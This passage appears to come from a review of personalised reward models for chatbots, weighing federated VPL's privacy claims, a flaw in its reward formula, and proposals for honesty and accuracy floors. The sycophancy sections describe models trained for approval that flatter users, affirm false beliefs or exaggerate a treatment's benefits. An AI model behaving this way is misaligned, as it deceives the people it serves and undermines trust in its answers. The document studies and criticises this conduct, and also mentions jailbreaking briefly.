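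Koo and colleagues use federated learning to keep people's comparisons on their own devices. In each round, a server sends the current model to 5 or 10 devices, which train it on their users' comparisons. Each device then sends back:

- its updated model parameters,
- the average mean and the variance of its user's latent, and
- the number of comparisons it used.

The server averages the parameters. It also stores the latents and sends them to the devices in the next round, where they become the peaks of the mixture prior. The method also groups users by their latents and gives each group a target point, and training pulls the users' latents towards their group's point. The server then uses the latents to train a chatbot that takes z as an input.

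The comparisons stay on the device, but the server receives the user's profile, 64 numbers (256 bytes) that are supposed to predict their preferences, and passes it on to other people's devices. Even so few numbers can reveal a lot about someone. In the experiments, knowing a user's group could reveal whether they judged helpfulness or harmlessness, and with comparisons about politics, it might reveal how they vote.

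Koo and colleagues describe the method as preserving privacy, but they don't measure how much privacy it provides. They don't use differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person's data. They also don't use secure aggregation, which lets a server see the sum of many users' updates but not the individual updates. It would be hard to add because the server needs individual users' latents to group users and build the prior. Finally, they don't test whether an attacker could reconstruct someone's comparisons from the updates.

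Running both the encoder and a small chatbot on the user's device could protect new users better, because their latents would never have to leave it. Koo and colleagues tested ten users who had taken no part in training, and the encoder inferred their latents without any change to the model. The users who helped to train the system would still have shared their latents.

**How well it works.** Koo and colleagues divided Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data so that half of the users had only helpfulness comparisons and half had only harmlessness comparisons. They then asked a GPT-4 model to compare each trained chatbot's answers with those of the same model before training. These are the win rates for Gemma-2B:

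| Method | Helpfulness, 10 users | Harmlessness, 10 users | Helpfulness, 100 users | Harmlessness, 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated DPO, one policy for all | 52.3 | 83.1 | 41.2 | 75.3 |
| Federated VPL, ordinary prior | 66.8 | 89.2 | 53.3 | 80.4 |
| Koo and colleagues' method | 73.2 | 96.3 | 60.2 | 92.5 |

The method also did nearly as well with new users. Its helpfulness win rate was 65% for users who had taken part in training and 63% for those who hadn't, while federated VPL's fell from 56% to 49%. But each evaluation used at most 30 responses. A win rate of 73% from 30 independent comparisons has a standard error of about 8 points, which is more than the method's lead over federated VPL. The judge always saw the trained model's answer first, so any preference for the first answer would have raised the win rates.

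**Whether the latent responds to content.** The published formula for the reward model has a more basic problem. The model sees two responses and predicts which one the user will choose:

log-odds of choosing the first response = score from the text + adjustment from z

The adjustment depends only on z. Suppose the adjustment is 1 for some user. If the text alone gives the first response a 60% chance of being preferred, the adjustment raises this to 80%. If the two responses swap places, the text gives the new first response a 40% chance, and the adjustment raises that to 64%. The adjustment favours whichever response comes first, regardless of content. A user who cares about harmlessness needs an adjustment that favours the harmless response in either position, and this formula can't provide one.

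The model could still do well during training, because the encoder calculates z from the same labelled pair whose label the model has to predict. If the encoder's input contains any information about which response came first, z can encode the label. VPL avoids both problems because its reward network combines z with each response separately and its encoder uses other comparisons by the same person.

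Koo and colleagues show that the latents of the two kinds of user form separate clusters. However, training pulls latents towards each group's target point, so some separation would appear anyway. The harmlessness comparisons also tend to contain more harmful requests than the other kind, so the clusters may reflect what the conversations were about rather than what the users wanted.

If the code follows the published formula, the higher win rates cannot come from a reward that favours different content for different users. They may come from the small adapter matrices in the language model, which the appendix lists among the trained parts.

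### When a user rewards flattery

A personalised reward predicts what a particular user will approve of, which isn't always what is good for them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe the general problem of sycophancy, in which a model trained for approval learns to agree with people even when it should correct them, because people reward agreement more consistently than correction.

Personalisation could make this better or worse, depending on the user. Suppose users state a false belief, and a chatbot can either correct it or agree. Half the users choose the correction 80% of the time, and the other half choose agreement 80% of the time. A single reward scores the two answers equally, so if both start out equally likely, everyone gets the correction half the time. A personalised reward scores each group's preferred answer 1.39 higher than the other. If τ is 0.2, the first group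 gets the correction 99.9% of the time and the second group almost never does.

The second group may not really want this. Kazeev and Phan point out that people say they want accurate and honest answers, but favour agreeable ones when they compare two responses. VPL infers z from comparisons, so it learns the preference for agreeable answers. A survey could instead ask people what they would prefer if their belief turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan consider such questions only a partial improvement, because people's existing beliefs can still influence their replies.

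The effect could also grow over time. Once a chatbot mostly agrees with someone, that person's later comparisons will mostly be between two agreeable answers, so the encoder will have little data showing that they would accept a correction. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) similarly argues that, in RLHF generally, a system may represent a population's disagreements well and still defer to each user during a conversation, and the preference data from those conversations then help train the next model.

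The paper reports signs of this in two frontier models when prompts pressure them. That is evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it doesn't show whether a personalised reward makes a model yield to pressure more often. The usual tests of VPL and its successors can't show that either, because a reward model that scores flattery highly for someone who likes it predicts that person's choices correctly.

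VPL's test data show how easily a reward model can learn to treat honesty as a matter of taste. In the 2024 version of UF-P-2, the two users disagree about every pair, so to correctly predict the choices of the user who judges by helpfulness, the model must prefer the response with the lower honesty rating. These users are artificial, but a model would learn in the same way from real people who made such choices.

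Poddar and colleagues see safety benefits in personalisation. They suggest that when objectives conflict, users may find it easier to jailbreak a model that can't adapt, which means getting around its safety training. They also propose that a model could refuse to answer when it is still uncertain what the user wants. But a user's preferences can be both clear and dangerous. Someone who consistently chooses the more detailed instructions for an attack gives the encoder a clear signal, so this rule would not stop the model from answering.

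Koo and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation could create filter bubbles and reinforce harmful biases. They say their method reduces the risk because it models harmlessness explicitly. Yet half of their users have only helpfulness comparisons, and modelling harmlessness as a preference of other users doesn't impose it on those users.

One remedy for entrenched views is Overton pluralism, which would show people the positions that others hold. Researchers have done little work on this. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism each pursued and the people each compared the model with. Of the 38 resulting entries (some papers counted more than once), only 4 concerned Overton pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and 18 distributional pluralism.

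### A floor that preferences can't override

Kazeev and Phan accept the pluralist objection to averaging, and agree that there is no single "humanity" for an AI system to match. But they think matching everybody's actual values would be dangerous, because some of those values make societies corrupt, poor or badly governed. Where bribery is normal, for example, a model that follows local preferences would help people arrange bribes.

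They propose a minimum standard that applies to everyone. A model should aim to solve the user's actual problem while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, it can adapt its language, tone and assumptions. It can also take different sides on the many trade-offs where reasonable values differ, such as whether education should aim at higher earnings or greater autonomy.

Each part of the floor has a test that doesn't depend on approval. Developers could check accuracy with forecasting scores, and competence with results such as whether a patient recovers. They could check honesty by rephrasing a question and seeing whether the confidence a model expresses matches its internal probabilities. For lawfulness, Kazeev and Phan look to measures of how predictably a country applies its rules.

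Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints, so a high enough reward can't outweigh them. The difference matters for a method like VPL, whose rewards can have different scales for different users. Suppose that a flattering falsehood scores 1.4 higher than the truth for one user, and 14 higher for another whose rewards happen to have a larger scale. A penalty of 5 for false statements would stop the flattery only for the first user. A rule that removes false answers before the reward model scores them would stop it for both:

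maximise: r(y, z) over the responses y that satisfy every constraint

If no useful response satisfies them all, the model can refuse.

Treating honesty as a constraint also rules out lies that would benefit the user. A model trained only to produce good outcomes might learn to exaggerate how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan regard this as the counterpart of flattery, which deceives users to win approval rather than for their own good.

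Kazeev and Phan's minimum standard of honesty allows some compromise. They accept that people would abandon an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch, so they would let the model write a persuasive one but not invent a customer's testimonial. They argue that the standard should be higher than that of the surrounding society, and that developers should raise it as institutions allow. When a law requires a model to leave something out, as the European "right to be forgotten" can, they would comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission. They treat laws that force a model to state falsehoods as a separate and harder case.

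Most pluralists don't reject limits. Sorensen and colleagues call for more discussion of "desirable customization bounds", and Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that leading pluralist frameworks recognise the need for constraints. The disagreement is over whether constraints or the representation of different views should come first, and who decides what the constraints mean.

A pluralist can reply that a floor doesn't remove contested values, because someone still has to interpret it. People disagree about when persuasion becomes dishonest and which laws deserve respect. Kazeev and Phan leave how strict honesty should be to a practical compromise. They list cultural bias and democratic legitimacy among the objections to their view, and *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* asks whose idea of "principled" behaviour should count.

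Another approach, which Kazeev and Phan attribute to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is for everyone affected to negotiate the standards. Kazeev and Phan object that if some parties hold values that violate the floor, the group could endorse those values. That could happen, but a floor that one company writes can also be wrong, and the people it affects may have no way to change it.

The case for a floor is strongest for claims that can be checked. A user's politics shouldn't change a model's answer about who the president of South Africa is, and a pluralist would lose little by agreeing. The case is weaker for lawfulness, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust. Kazeev and Phan say they are defending predictable and impartial rules, not every statute, but a developer would still have to decide which statutes to follow.

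### Who would set the limits

Poddar and colleagues cite *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), an earlier proposal to let users personalise a model within limits set by governments and the model's provider. Its lead author, Hannah Rose Kirk, also led the PRISM study.

Governments can make limits on personalisation binding, but Kazeev and Phan note that some governments require models to endorse particular claims, so developers must obey or leave the market. Companies can act faster, but they risk losing customers to a competitor whose model is more agreeable. Users could set their own limits, though those who most enjoy flattery are probably the least likely to turn it off. Developers could also consult a group chosen like a citizens' assembly, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest for collecting feedback. The group could decide which topics a model should adapt on, but it would need some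 authority over the company to make its decision count.

The limits also have to work technically, whoever sets them. A developer could personalise answers about recipes and writing style but use one shared reward for medicine or elections. The developer would then have to stop the system from using z on the restricted topics. Leaving medical and political questions out of the survey would not be enough, because answers on one subject can help predict views on another, as they did to a small extent in Xu and colleagues' PrimeX test. The developer would also need a reliable way to recognise restricted topics, since a question about diet may be about a recipe or about diabetes.

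There is little public evidence on how personalised reward models work in practice. The published tests of VPL, SPL, VRF, P3L and the federated method use simulated users or existing datasets, not assistants in everyday use. PReF's test with 28 volunteers came closer, but each person made only 30 choices. None of these experiments followed a person for months while an assistant adapted to them, and flattery might take that long to change what someone believes.
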